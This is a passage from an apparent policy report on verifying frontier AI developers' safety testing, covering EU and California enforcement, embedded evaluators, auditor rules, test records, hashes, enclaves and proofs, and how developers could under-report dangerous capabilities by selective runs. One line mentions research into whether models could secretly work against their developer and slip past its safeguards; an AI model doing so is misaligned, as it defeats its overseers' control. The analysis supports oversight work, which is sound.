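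The DSA probably has an advantage over the AI Act in staffing. In 2024 alone, the Commission hired 51 people to work on the DSA, sent about 100 information requests and opened nine proceedings. Many of those hired could work from documents and from what they saw on the platforms. The AI Office's small unit needs people who can run dangerous-capability tests, and AI companies also compete to hire them.

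The effect of American pressure is harder to judge. Of the three companies fined, the only American one received the smallest fine, and the other two were Chinese. Three cases are too few to show favouritism, especially as the violations differed and AliExpress's fine covered failures to reduce risks as well as to assess them. Washington's support for X has not stopped the Commission from acting against another American company. *Meta faces fines* (2026) reports that on 3 December, ten weeks after the Justice Department's application, the Commission accused Meta of failing to protect users from scam advertisements. But most of the leading AI developers are American, so if the AI Office built up its record on Chinese companies first, it would delay its most important cases.

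OpenAI now falls under both the AI Act and the DSA. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the DSA, so OpenAI must assess the systemic risks of that service. The Commission could therefore use its more experienced DSA team to handle some complaints about ChatGPT, but not complaints about dangerous tests on models that OpenAI has never released.

### When a first contested fine might come

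The Commission has not opened formal AI Act proceedings, so the natural starting point for an estimate is its first information request. In the three DSA cases, the time from that request to the fine was:

- Temu: 28 June 2024 to 28 May 2026, or 699 days
- X: 12 October 2023 to 5 December 2025, or 785 days
- AliExpress: 6 November 2023 to 20 July 2026, or 987 days

Mätzler dates the first AI Act requests to 24 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which would move every result by five days. It may be more realistic to count from 6 November, when OpenAI and Anthropic received further questions, because those concerned particular incidents.

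| Starting point | At Temu's pace | At X's pace | At AliExpress's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 August 2026 | 23 July 2028 | 17 October 2028 | 7 May 2029 |
| 6 November 2026 | 5 October 2028 | 30 December 2028 | 20 July 2029 |

The middle of this range is around the end of 2028, if one of the current inquiries leads to a fine at all. But the estimate is based only on finished cases, which makes DSA enforcement look faster than it is. For example, the investigation that led to the December findings against Meta had already lasted 947 days without a final decision. The shortage of evaluators and the lack of settled testing standards also point to a later date, so the first half of 2029 seems a better guess for a fine over inadequate testing.

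A fine for a false or incomplete answer to an information request could come a year or more earlier, since it needs no proof of bad testing. A settlement could be even quicker. TikTok gave up a rewards programme in August 2024, 105 days after the Commission opened proceedings over it.

If the company appealed, the fine would remain in dispute into the 2030s. Zalando waited 29 months from its designation to a first judgment, and a similar wait after a fine in early 2029 would last until mid-2031. A further appeal could prolong the dispute by years. Google lost its last challenge to a €4.1 billion competition fine in July 2026, eight years after the Commission imposed it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google loses final appeal over record €4.1 billion EU Android fine*).

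## Reviewing documents, inspecting on site and using independent verifiers

Regulators have four ways to check an AI developer's account of its own testing. They can review documents, inspect the developer's offices, station examiners there for months or years, or rely on independent verifiers, which are outside bodies that test models or audit a company's compliance. In a case against the online marketplace Temu, for example, the European Commission could show that the company had underestimated its risks because an independent organisation had bought products from the site and tested them.

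Suppose a developer states in its transparency report that a biology evaluation found no serious uplift. Uplift is the help a model adds to what a person could already do with a search engine and textbooks. The developer asked the model 200 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong. It answered 96 correctly, or 48 per cent, and the developer's framework sets the threshold for concern at 60 per cent. These figures are accurate, but the developer has left out four things:

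- It tested a version from March and released one with six more weeks of training.
- A software fault cut off 40 answers, and the developer marked them all wrong. Without them, the score is 96 out of 160, or exactly 60 per cent.
- An engineer pointed out the fault in a staff chat ten days before publication.
- The testers gave the model one attempt at each question and no web search, so nobody knows how well it would do with more help.

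| | Desk review | On-site inspection | Embedded examiner | Independent verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older version tested | Only if the documents identify the version | Yes | Yes, before release | Yes, with access to both versions |
| 40 answers cut off | Only with the raw results | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the raw results |
| Engineer's warning | Unlikely | Probably, if inspectors can search messages | Probably, on the day | Only if its access covers staff messages |
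| Weak elicitation | Visible if the method is described, but its effect is unknown | Same | Can ask for a better test | Can run a better test |
| Staff needed | A few analysts for all developers | A specialist team for days or weeks | Several specialists per developer for months | A specialist testing team |
| Secrets exposed | Few | Test tasks, internal messages | Potentially almost everything | Test tasks, and the model itself |

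### The case for desk review

A desk reviewer would first check whether the developer had promised in its framework to test the version it released. She would then look for the test date and the number of attempts, and request them if they were missing. With the raw results file, she could probably find the 40 incomplete answers in an afternoon. In California, the Attorney General would have to subpoena that file.

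Desk review takes few enough resources that a regulator can cover every filing by every developer. The Midas Project, a small nonprofit with no access to OpenAI's records, noticed the missing risk tiers by reading what OpenAI had published. Documents also commit a company to a specific account, which a prosecutor can later compare with its internal records. A reviewer can do much of this without seeing the biological tasks, which would be dangerous if they leaked.

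How much a reviewer can find depends on what the documents must contain. Ziosi and colleagues say several early choices will affect California's oversight for years, including how detailed frameworks are, which companies the rules cover and how officials sort incident reports by urgency. If California required developers to state the model version, tools and number of attempts for each test, a reviewer could spot two of the four problems in the example from the documents alone.

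Desk review is much weaker against deliberate fraud, because a company that invents a result can invent the paperwork too. In the example, the developer could also supply a spreadsheet of 200 marks without the answers, and a reviewer could not tell from it that 40 of the answers were incomplete.

### On-site inspection

Inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can enter a drug factory, copy its records and take samples. Since 2012, federal law has treated a drug as adulterated, and therefore illegal to sell, if the factory's owner delays or refuses an inspection. In a factory's laboratory, inspectors compare the reported results with the original data on the instruments. At an AI company, inspectors using the same method would open the test logs on the company's servers, where any incomplete answers would be easy to see.

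An unannounced inspection is likely to find more than an announced one. The FDA used to give foreign factories weeks of notice, but in 2014 it began a trial of inspections in India with little or no notice. The journalist Katherine Eban reported that the share of inspections leading to the FDA's most serious classification rose by almost 60 per cent. The FDA did not choose the factories at random and was already worried about Indian manufacturers, so the lack of notice may not explain the whole increase. But with a few weeks' notice, the developer in the example could rerun the faulty test and present the new results as the original ones, unless its records had reliable timestamps.

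Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act provides for this kind of inspection. SB 53 gives no official a right to enter a developer's offices or question its staff there. The Commission can evaluate a model, but none of the AI Act's four enforcement provisions lets it enter a company's premises, as it can under the Digital Services Act. In the biology example, the Commission could test the model's abilities itself, but it would have to ask the developer for the engineer's message.

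Inspectors must understand AI evaluations well enough to know which logs to open, and people with that expertise could earn far more at the companies they inspect. An inspection also covers only a few days, so inspectors who visit in February cannot check a test that the developer runs in March.

### Embedded examiners

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at power plants since 1978, normally at least two at each site. They have the same access as regular plant employees, and the operator may not alert its staff to their presence. The agency moves them after seven years at most, so that they do not become too close to the operator.

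Resident inspectors can still miss a serious problem. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The corrosion had developed over several years while resident inspectors worked there. It is hard to measure how many problems they have prevented, because every operating American plant has resident inspectors and so there is no comparison group.

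An embedded examiner's main advantage is that she can act early. In the biology example, she could read the engineer's warning on the day he posted it and ask the developer to repeat the test before publishing anything. An inspector who arrived a year later could only help prove a violation.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, several large AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. In it, they pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* pointed out that nobody had settled who would pay the evaluators, what they could see or whom they would report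 to.

By mid-October Anthropic had given employee-level access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, with six researchers working inside the company. Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, and that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the company's paperwork. Six people cannot review everything, just as two inspectors at a nuclear plant cannot, but a small team can still be useful if it decides what to examine and the company cannot predict its choice. There is some sign that METR is willing to disagree with Anthropic. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR has questioned the methodology of a risk report while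 accepting that the risk was low.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations on 16 November, the day California sued it. They are narrower:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which the model learns from rewards.
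- Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models to help monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the AI commentator thezvi welcomes these agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The engagements are short, the evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and they can talk only to certain staff. None of the evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is what an SB 53 regulator most needs to know. The agreements would not help with the biology example either, because they concern alignment and safeguards.

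Apollo's terms with OpenAI show what an evaluator may have to accept. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions, but it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If the engineer in the example told an evaluator about the cut-off answers, the evaluator would have to find them in the logs or wait for the company to confirm the account before publishing it. If the company refused to confirm it, the evaluator could still report the refusal.

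Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. CNBC reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Such fear could limit what embedded evaluators learn, even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals.

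METR and Apollo work under agreements with the companies, unlike nuclear inspectors, who work for the government. The published arrangements do not require either evaluator to report a suspected violation to California, and either AI company could decline to renew its agreement.

### Independent verifiers in Illinois and California

An independent verifier with access to the released model can run the test the developer should have run. In the biology example, it could allow web search and ten attempts at each question. If the model then scored 75 per cent, the developer's conclusion would look wrong, even if everyone there had believed it. The developer could still dispute the new test. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results show much about a model outside the settings in which it was tested.

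California has considered mandatory audits twice. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required annual audits from 2026 and let the Attorney General see the unredacted report on request, according to the California Legislature's summary. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement, according to the California Assembly.

Illinois will therefore be the first to require audits, starting in 2028. In the biology example, an auditor with the broad access SB 315 grants could find the incomplete answers and probably the engineer's warning. The auditor would have little basis to object to the lack of web search if the developer had not promised it in its framework, and the developer might redact the paragraph about the software fault before officials saw the report.

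On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that regulate auditors. Under AB 1405, from 1 January 2029 nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit in California without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes the main rules. Auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or take on an audit if a financial or business interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They may not use anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked at the audited company and was responsible there for the subject of the audit. They must keep their reports and evidence for ten years.

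SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of auditors, called independent verification organisations, which must show expertise in assessing AI risks. Each will report every year on its methods, governance and any funding that could affect its independence. Governor Newsom ordered the agency to publish the criteria for these organisations by 1 May 2027 and to complete its main work on the auditor registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

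Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. SB 813 offers a modest incentive, because a company that commissions an audit can cite it if someone later sues over harm caused by its model. The audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the lawsuit, though Mondaq notes that the phrase's exact meaning is unclear.

AB 1405 may also not cover some of the most important work. It defines a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a developer needs to comply with state law. A check on whether a developer followed its SB 53 framework seems to qualify. But an organisation that only measured how well a model answers virology questions could argue that it was testing the model rather than the developer's controls, and so did not have to register.

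Licensing does not guarantee careful audits. American accountants were licensed long before the Enron scandal, after which Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect their work. The board inspects the largest audit firms every year. In 46 per cent of the audits its inspectors reviewed in 2023, and 39 per cent in 2024, the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so these rates probably overstate the problem across all audits, and a badly supported opinion can still be correct. But the rates are high for a profession with detailed standards and long experience, which AI auditors lack.

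Even these inspections were open to cheating. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect, and the firm later paid a $50 million penalty. According to Mondaq, California's AB 1405 lets the Government Operations Agency investigate alleged violations and remove an auditor from the registry. Those investigations respond to complaints, so the state would probably also need routine inspections to learn how good auditors' work is.

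### The November 2026 proposal

The recommendations in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* would go much further, but they would need legislation to take effect. The Government Operations Agency prepared the report with four outside experts, and Newsom released it on 18 November.

The agency wants the state to set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that licensed verifiers would turn the standards into test procedures, get sufficient access to models and give regulators their unredacted findings. The state could revoke the licence of a verifier that lacked independence or technical skill.

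In the biology example, the verifier would judge the test against the state's standard, so switching off web search could be a failing even if the developer's framework never mentioned it. Officials would also read about the 40 incomplete answers, which an Illinois developer might be able to redact. But the state would first have to write a good standard for biological testing, and scientists have yet to agree on one.

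Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly with the Legislature on independent verification, and legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Congress may set up its own system. A bill that six House members proposed in July would have the Commerce Department accredit the auditors, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026).

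Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology argues in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that compulsory audits may encourage companies to do only the minimum and can make it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, worries more that companies will test for show if the law requires too little of them. Both problems seem real. A developer that has invited METR in may speak more openly than one facing a compulsory audit, but it can also end the visit, so a state would be unwise to rely on invitations alone.

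### Who chooses and pays the verifier

Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. CalMatters quoted him in its report on the November proposal. Bauer-Kahan has heard much the same from evaluators, and asks what they avoid saying to keep their access and contracts.

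Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the problem to the bond-rating business before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could shop around for a favourable rating. She wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common fund, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. In a signed letter, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators have asked companies to leave evaluators full editorial control. They also want each company to give several groups the same access as its own safety staff.

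A common fund would solve only part of the problem Saurous described, which was whether a company would want to work with METR again. A company could still exclude a critical evaluator whose salary came from someone else. The November proposal addresses this more directly, with a recommendation that lawmakers consider having state officials assign verifiers to developers. But Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whose favourable comments appear in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), noted that the proposal leaves open who selects the verifiers and who pays them. It also includes a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay to auditors, which suggests that the companies would go on paying.

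Anthropic welcomed the proposal in general terms. Its chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, who contributed to the Carnegie study, said the proposal moved the conversation on independent evaluation forward.

There is good evidence from pollution auditing that assigning auditors works. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues ran a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants had chosen and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central pool and had other technicians repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much assignment achieved alone. It is also easier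 to catch a false chimney reading than to prove that a biology test was too weak.

Assigning verifiers requires a reasonable number of qualified ones, and few exist now. METR, Apollo and Transluce all have agreements with OpenAI. If California applied AB 1405's rule on business interests strictly, it might have to bar the organisations that know OpenAI's models best from auditing them.

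## Records that show which model was tested and how

Before an inspector or independent verifier can check a test, they have to know which model the developer tested. During training, a developer saves many checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). It can run each checkpoint with different system prompts, which are instructions given before a user types anything, and with or without safeguards such as filters that block dangerous questions. Testers also use a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and memory. Changing any of these can change the score, so "we tested the model" could mean any of hundreds of different tests.

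The definition of a model in the EU's Code of Practice allows one model to have many versions, with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A risk assessment should generally cover the widely used versions and the most advanced ones, including those with few or no safeguards. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no comparable definition.

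### Meta's Llama 4 leaderboard entry

In April 2025 Meta published a Chatbot Arena result for a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that the public could not get. Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard on which people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. That version came second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* explains that it was optimised for conversation.

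LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, then released more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the ranked variant consistently gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. LMArena also ranked the version Meta had released, which finished below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. A social media post quoted in that article put it in 32nd place.

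Meta had a partial defence, because it had labelled the entry "Experimental" and LMArena did not expressly forbid customised versions, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. But Meta had not pointed out that the result did not apply to the model people could download. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer and announced new leaderboard policies.

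The leaderboard measured popularity, so Meta had a reason to enter its most appealing version, whereas a company facing a dangerous-capability test would have a reason to submit its least capable one. The company could also keep relying on an old result, much as the insulation maker Kingspan relied on a fire test of an earlier version of its product. Outsiders could check Maverick because Meta had published the weights, but they would need the company's records to check a closed model.

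### A record good enough to repeat a test

A useful test record would let a competent outsider repeat the test and get a similar result. The sample record below is for the hypothetical biology test from the discussion of inspections, in which a developer reported a score of 48 per cent against a threshold of 60. The hashes, abbreviated here, are short codes that each identify a file.

| Field | Specimen entry | What a reviewer learns |
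|---|---|---|
| Weight hash | Tested: 4be1…90c7. Released: a83d…17f2 | The company released different weights from those it tested |
| Checkpoint date | Tested: 12 March 2026. Released: 23 April 2026 | The test missed six weeks of training |
| Safeguards | Input and output filters off; training to refuse dangerous requests left in place | Refusals may have lowered the score |
| Harness | Version 2.3; no web search; answers limited to 512 tokens by mistake, instead of 4,096 | The model had little room to reason |
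| Prompts | System prompt and 200 questions, stored securely; hash c05e…2b44 | Nobody has changed the questions since |
| Attempts | One per question | The effect of repeated attempts is unknown |
| Computing budget | At most 102,400 tokens of output | The testers made a small effort |
| Raw transcripts | 200 files; hash 77d9…e310 | A reviewer can read every answer |
| Scoring rule | Comparison with an answer key; incomplete answers count as wrong | The rule turned a software fault into wrong answers |
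| Exclusions | None; 40 answers reached the limit | The score is 96 of 200, or 96 of the 160 complete answers |
| Corrections | 27 April: an engineer reports the 40 incomplete answers | The company knew before it published |
| Signatures | Head of testing, 20 March; executive who approved release, 1 May | Investigators know whom to question |

This record shows all four of the developer's omissions. The raw transcripts are the most important entry because the developer could write every other line without running the test. They also let a reviewer apply a different scoring rule later. The developer should keep the virology questions in secure storage and give a regulator only their hash until someone needs to read the questions.

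Even with a perfect record, a second run would rarely produce the same score, because a model usually picks its words partly at random. If the model has a 48 per cent chance of answering each of 200 questions correctly, the standard deviation of its score is the square root of 0.48 × 0.52 ÷ 200, or about 3.5 percentage points. A second score of 45 or 52 per cent would therefore be unremarkable, but 65 per cent would suggest an error in the record.

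### What developers must keep

None of the rules in California, New York or the EU Code expressly requires a developer to keep a complete set of raw transcripts.

| Rule | What the developer must keep | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Information it redacted from a published document | Five years |
| RAISE Act as first passed (repealed) | Details of tests and results sufficient for others to replicate the procedure | While the model is deployed, plus five years |
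| RAISE Act as amended | Information it redacted from a published document | Five years |
| EU Code, evaluations | A detailed description of evaluations, with their results and strategies | At least ten years after the model goes on the market |
| EU Code, serious incidents | All relevant information gathered | At least five years from the incident or the documentation, whichever is later |

The five-year retention rule in California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025) covers only redacted passages, so a company that writes a vaguer report has to keep less.

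New York originally had a much better rule. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) made large developers record the specific tests and results used in any required assessment, in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure. The Attorney General could have sought up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, as well as a court order. The duty applied only "as and when reasonably possible", and a developer might have argued that others could replicate its procedure without its transcripts. But a developer that kept no test records would plainly have broken the law.

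The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the act, dropped this duty. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, the codified text, has only the same five-year redaction rule as California. A separate bill on the New York State Senate's website, still in committee in May 2026, would require large developers to keep an outside verifier's report for at least five years and show officials an unredacted version on request. That would preserve the verifier's conclusions, but not necessarily the developer's test logs.

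General law fills part of the gap. An American company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence, and courts can penalise companies that destroy it, so OpenAI presumably has to keep its logs of the July tests. But a developer that nobody is investigating can lawfully delete its logs a month after release, and the Attorney General may not learn of a problem until a year later.

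The EU Code is more demanding. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must prepare a report for the AI Office with all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk. The report must explain how the signatory ran and scored the tests and how it elicited the model's abilities, and include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If the AI Office asks for more samples, the signatory must supply a sufficiently large number of them.

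Five samples can reveal a common fault but will usually miss a rare one. The chance that five random samples from the biology test contain at least one of the 40 incomplete answers is

1 − (160/200 × 159/199 × 158/198 × 157/197 × 156/196) ≈ 68%

With 20 samples the chance rises to about 99 per cent. But if only two of the 200 answers contained something alarming, five samples would include at least one of them about 5 per cent of the time. The calculation also assumes that the developer, who draws the samples, does so honestly. The AI Office could fix this by choosing the question numbers itself after the developer has committed to the full set of transcripts.

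The Code also allows a signatory to test one model and rely on the result for another. The signatory can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed if, among other conditions, the new model scores no higher on suitable lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible or immaterial differences. This avoids unnecessary repeat testing, but a regulator then needs records of both models and of the comparison between them.

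The European Commission may have more power over missing records than over bad tests. Its *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* explains that the ten-year documentation measure covers the part of the AI Act's Annex XI that applies to systemic-risk models. Article 53 of the Act requires providers to keep this documentation. The Commission can order compliance with that article, so it could probably make a company properly describe the test it ran.

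### Hashes and time-stamped logs

A company can alter the records it keeps. Cryptographic methods make later changes detectable, and some produce an attestation, which is signed evidence that a particular test was run on a particular model.

The simplest tool is a cryptographic hash. A program reads a file of any size and calculates a code of fixed length, typically 64 characters. The same file always gives the same code, while a change to a single weight gives a completely different one. Nobody can work backwards from the code to the weights, and finding a second file with the same code is impractical. A developer could send a regulator the hash of a checkpoint on the day of a test without revealing anything about the model. If the regulator later obtained the weights, it could recalculate the hash to check whether they matched the checkpoint.

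This is called a commitment, because the developer can no longer substitute another file unnoticed. Short records need an extra step. A test with 200 questions has only 201 possible scores, so anyone could hash them all and find the match. To prevent this, the developer appends a long random number to the score before hashing, and later reveals both.

A hash also doesn't show how much a model has changed. Compressing a model to run more cheaply changes the hash even if its answers barely change, and so does further training that makes it much more dangerous. A regulator that finds two different hashes knows that the weights differ but has to ask the developer how much that matters.

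To protect a whole series of records, a developer can chain them together. Each new entry contains the hash of the one before:

hash of entry *n* = H(hash of entry *n* − 1, record *n*)

If someone edits the third entry, its hash changes, and the fourth entry and everything after it no longer match. The developer could still recalculate the entire chain on its own computers, so it has to send the latest hash to an outsider at regular intervals, such as a regulator or a commercial time-stamping service. In the specimen, a developer that had filed its hashes in March could not replace the 40 incomplete answers in May without detection.

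This costs almost nothing and would be a sensible first requirement for any regulator. However, it protects false records as well as true ones. If a developer made up a result in March, the evidence would show that the record dated from March, but not that the result was made up.

### Secure hardware

To link a result to an actual run, a developer can use a trusted execution environment, often called an enclave. This is a sealed area of a processor that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. An attested test works roughly as follows:

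1. The developer and the auditor agree on the test code, and each can inspect it.
2. The enclave loads the code, the developer's weights and the auditor's questions, and calculates a hash of each.
3. The model answers the questions inside the enclave. The auditor never sees the weights, and the developer never sees the questions.
4. The processor signs a statement containing the hashes and the score, using a secret key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
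5. The auditor checks the signature and compares the weight hash with that of the released model.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype of this kind, which ran common benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1. The design suits cases where a regulator wants to keep its test questions secret and a developer wants to keep its model weights secret, because neither has to trust the other with that material.

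The slowdown from secure computing seems manageable. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), Jianwei Zhu and colleagues ran models of up to 70 billion parameters with and without Nvidia's secure mode. The slowdown was below 7 per cent for most typical queries and close to zero for the largest model. Frontier models run across many chips, so these results may not apply to them exactly, but the slowdown is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

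The method works only if the hardware can be trusted, and *Attestable Audits* acknowledges that this still means relying on the companies that make the hardware. Physical attacks are a further problem, because the developer usually owns or rents the machines and may have a motive to cheat. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that reads the traffic between a processor and its memory with equipment costing less than $1,000. They recovered secret signing keys from fully updated server hardware, and someone with such a key can forge an attestation. A regulator could reduce this risk by running the test in a data centre that the developer does not control.

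Tests of AI agents are harder to attest than question-and-answer tests. An agent may spend hours using a browser, a code repository and a practice network, but the enclave's signature covers only what happens inside the enclave. If the practice network is outside, the developer could weaken it, or cut the agent off halfway through, without affecting the signature.

Some developers may soon have suitable equipment anyway, because the Code asks signatories to use attested enclaves "as appropriate" to protect unreleased weights from theft. A company that already runs its models in such enclaves could produce signed test results with fairly little extra work.

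### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show a regulator that a model's calculation is correct without revealing the model's weights, so the regulator doesn't have to trust a chip. The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights. It then translates the calculation into a very large set of equations and produces a short proof that the equations hold for the committed weights, the given question and the stated answer. The regulator can check this proof on an ordinary computer.

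In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), Tobin South and colleagues combined cryptographic proofs of individual answers into an attestation that a model with fixed, private weights had achieved a stated test score. The method works in principle for any standard neural network, but they demonstrated it on models far smaller than frontier systems.

Producing the proofs takes a lot of computing. In *zkLLM* (2024), Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported proving one run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. At 15 minutes each on the same equipment, proving one answer to each of the 200 biology questions would take 50 hours, and proving ten answers to each would take about three weeks. Frontier models are many times larger, and agents write far longer transcripts. For now, a regulator would do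 better to use enclaves for whole tests, and perhaps proofs for a few randomly chosen answers.

### Checking the model that customers receive

A regulator can't use an attested test alone to confirm that a company is still serving the tested model to customers months later. The company might have updated the model, compressed it to save money or added a filter. An outsider who can only send questions through the company's interface can't hash the model's weights, so they have to compare its answers with those of the tested model.

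In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin developed a way to check whether a commercial service is running the same model as a reference copy. The tester sends the same prompts to both many times and measures how different the two sets of answers are. The tester then repeatedly shuffles the answers between the sets at random, measuring the difference each time. If the real difference is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, it is hard to explain by chance, and the two models probably differ.

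With an average of ten samples per prompt, the best test typically caught an altered model about three times in four (a median power of 77.4 per cent). In a check of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. The method would very likely have picked out the Maverick variant, whose long answers full of emoticons were easy to distinguish from the released model's.

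To check whether a closed model is the one that was tested, a regulator needs answers from the tested model for comparison, which is one more reason to keep raw transcripts. If the developer had stored several hundred of the tested checkpoint's answers to harmless prompts, the regulator could buy ordinary access to the product, send the same prompts and compare the answers. It would have to use the same system prompt and settings, since a new system prompt can change the answers even if the weights stay the same.

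A mismatch between the tested and public versions of a model is only a reason to ask questions. Companies update their products constantly, and a test with a 5 per cent false alarm rate, run weekly on an unchanged model, would raise a false alarm about every 20 weeks. A match is also weaker evidence than it looks, because two versions might answer ordinary questions identically and differ only on virology, where the public version's filters may stop the regulator from comparing them.

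### Runs that nobody logged

A developer could meet every standard described so far and still mislead a regulator. Records cannot establish that a test was good, because a developer can document and attest a test with too little elicitation as easily as any other. A record of one run also cannot show that there were no other runs.

Suppose a model has a 62 per cent chance of answering each of the 200 biology questions correctly, which puts its true ability above the 60 per cent threshold. It still has roughly a one in four chance of scoring below 60 per cent in a single run. If the developer runs the test five times, the chance that at least one score falls below the threshold is about 77 per cent. The developer could file that run, with genuine transcripts and a valid signature from an enclave, and delete the rest. It might not even think of this as cheating, because staff tend to look for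 a fault in the test when a score is surprisingly high, and are less likely to do so when it is reassuringly low.

Pre-registration makes it harder for a developer to report only its best test results. Medical researchers use it to stop companies from publishing only their successful drug trials. Before testing, an AI developer would file a short plan giving a hash of the model's weights, the questions, the number of runs, the scoring rule and the grounds for excluding an answer. If it registered five runs, it would have to account for all five results. It could repeat a run after a software fault, but it would have to record the fault and keep the original answers.

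The developer could still test a nearly identical checkpoint in private before it registers, learn which settings give a low score, and then register those settings. A regulator can look for such private tests by comparing the computing that the developer logged for its tests with the total that its machines used.

This comparison works only for large amounts of computing. A model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token it writes. If the biology model had 100 billion active parameters, one run of the test would use at most

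2 × 10^11 × 102,400 ≈ 2 × 10^16 operations

to write its answers. That is about one five-billionth of the 10^26 operations that define a frontier model, far too little to notice in a company's total. Even 1,000 attempts at a long agent task, at a million tokens each, would use only about one part in 500,000. Totals might expose an unreported training run that taught a model to do badly on dangerous questions, but they would miss a few afternoons of extra testing.

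Counting requests to each checkpoint would reveal more. Before a model is released, only the company's staff, its software and its invited testers can use it, and the servers can log each request automatically. If the servers handled 1,000 requests containing the biology questions and the developer's record accounts for 200, the developer would have to explain the other 800. The count is only as reliable as the software that keeps it, so the developer would have to send its running total to an outsider, as with the hashes. The count would also have to cover every copy of the weights. The Code already asks signatories to keep an internal registry of all devices and locations where they store unreleased weights, and a regulator could use it to check whether the count missed any copy.

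## Proving that a developer under-elicited a capability

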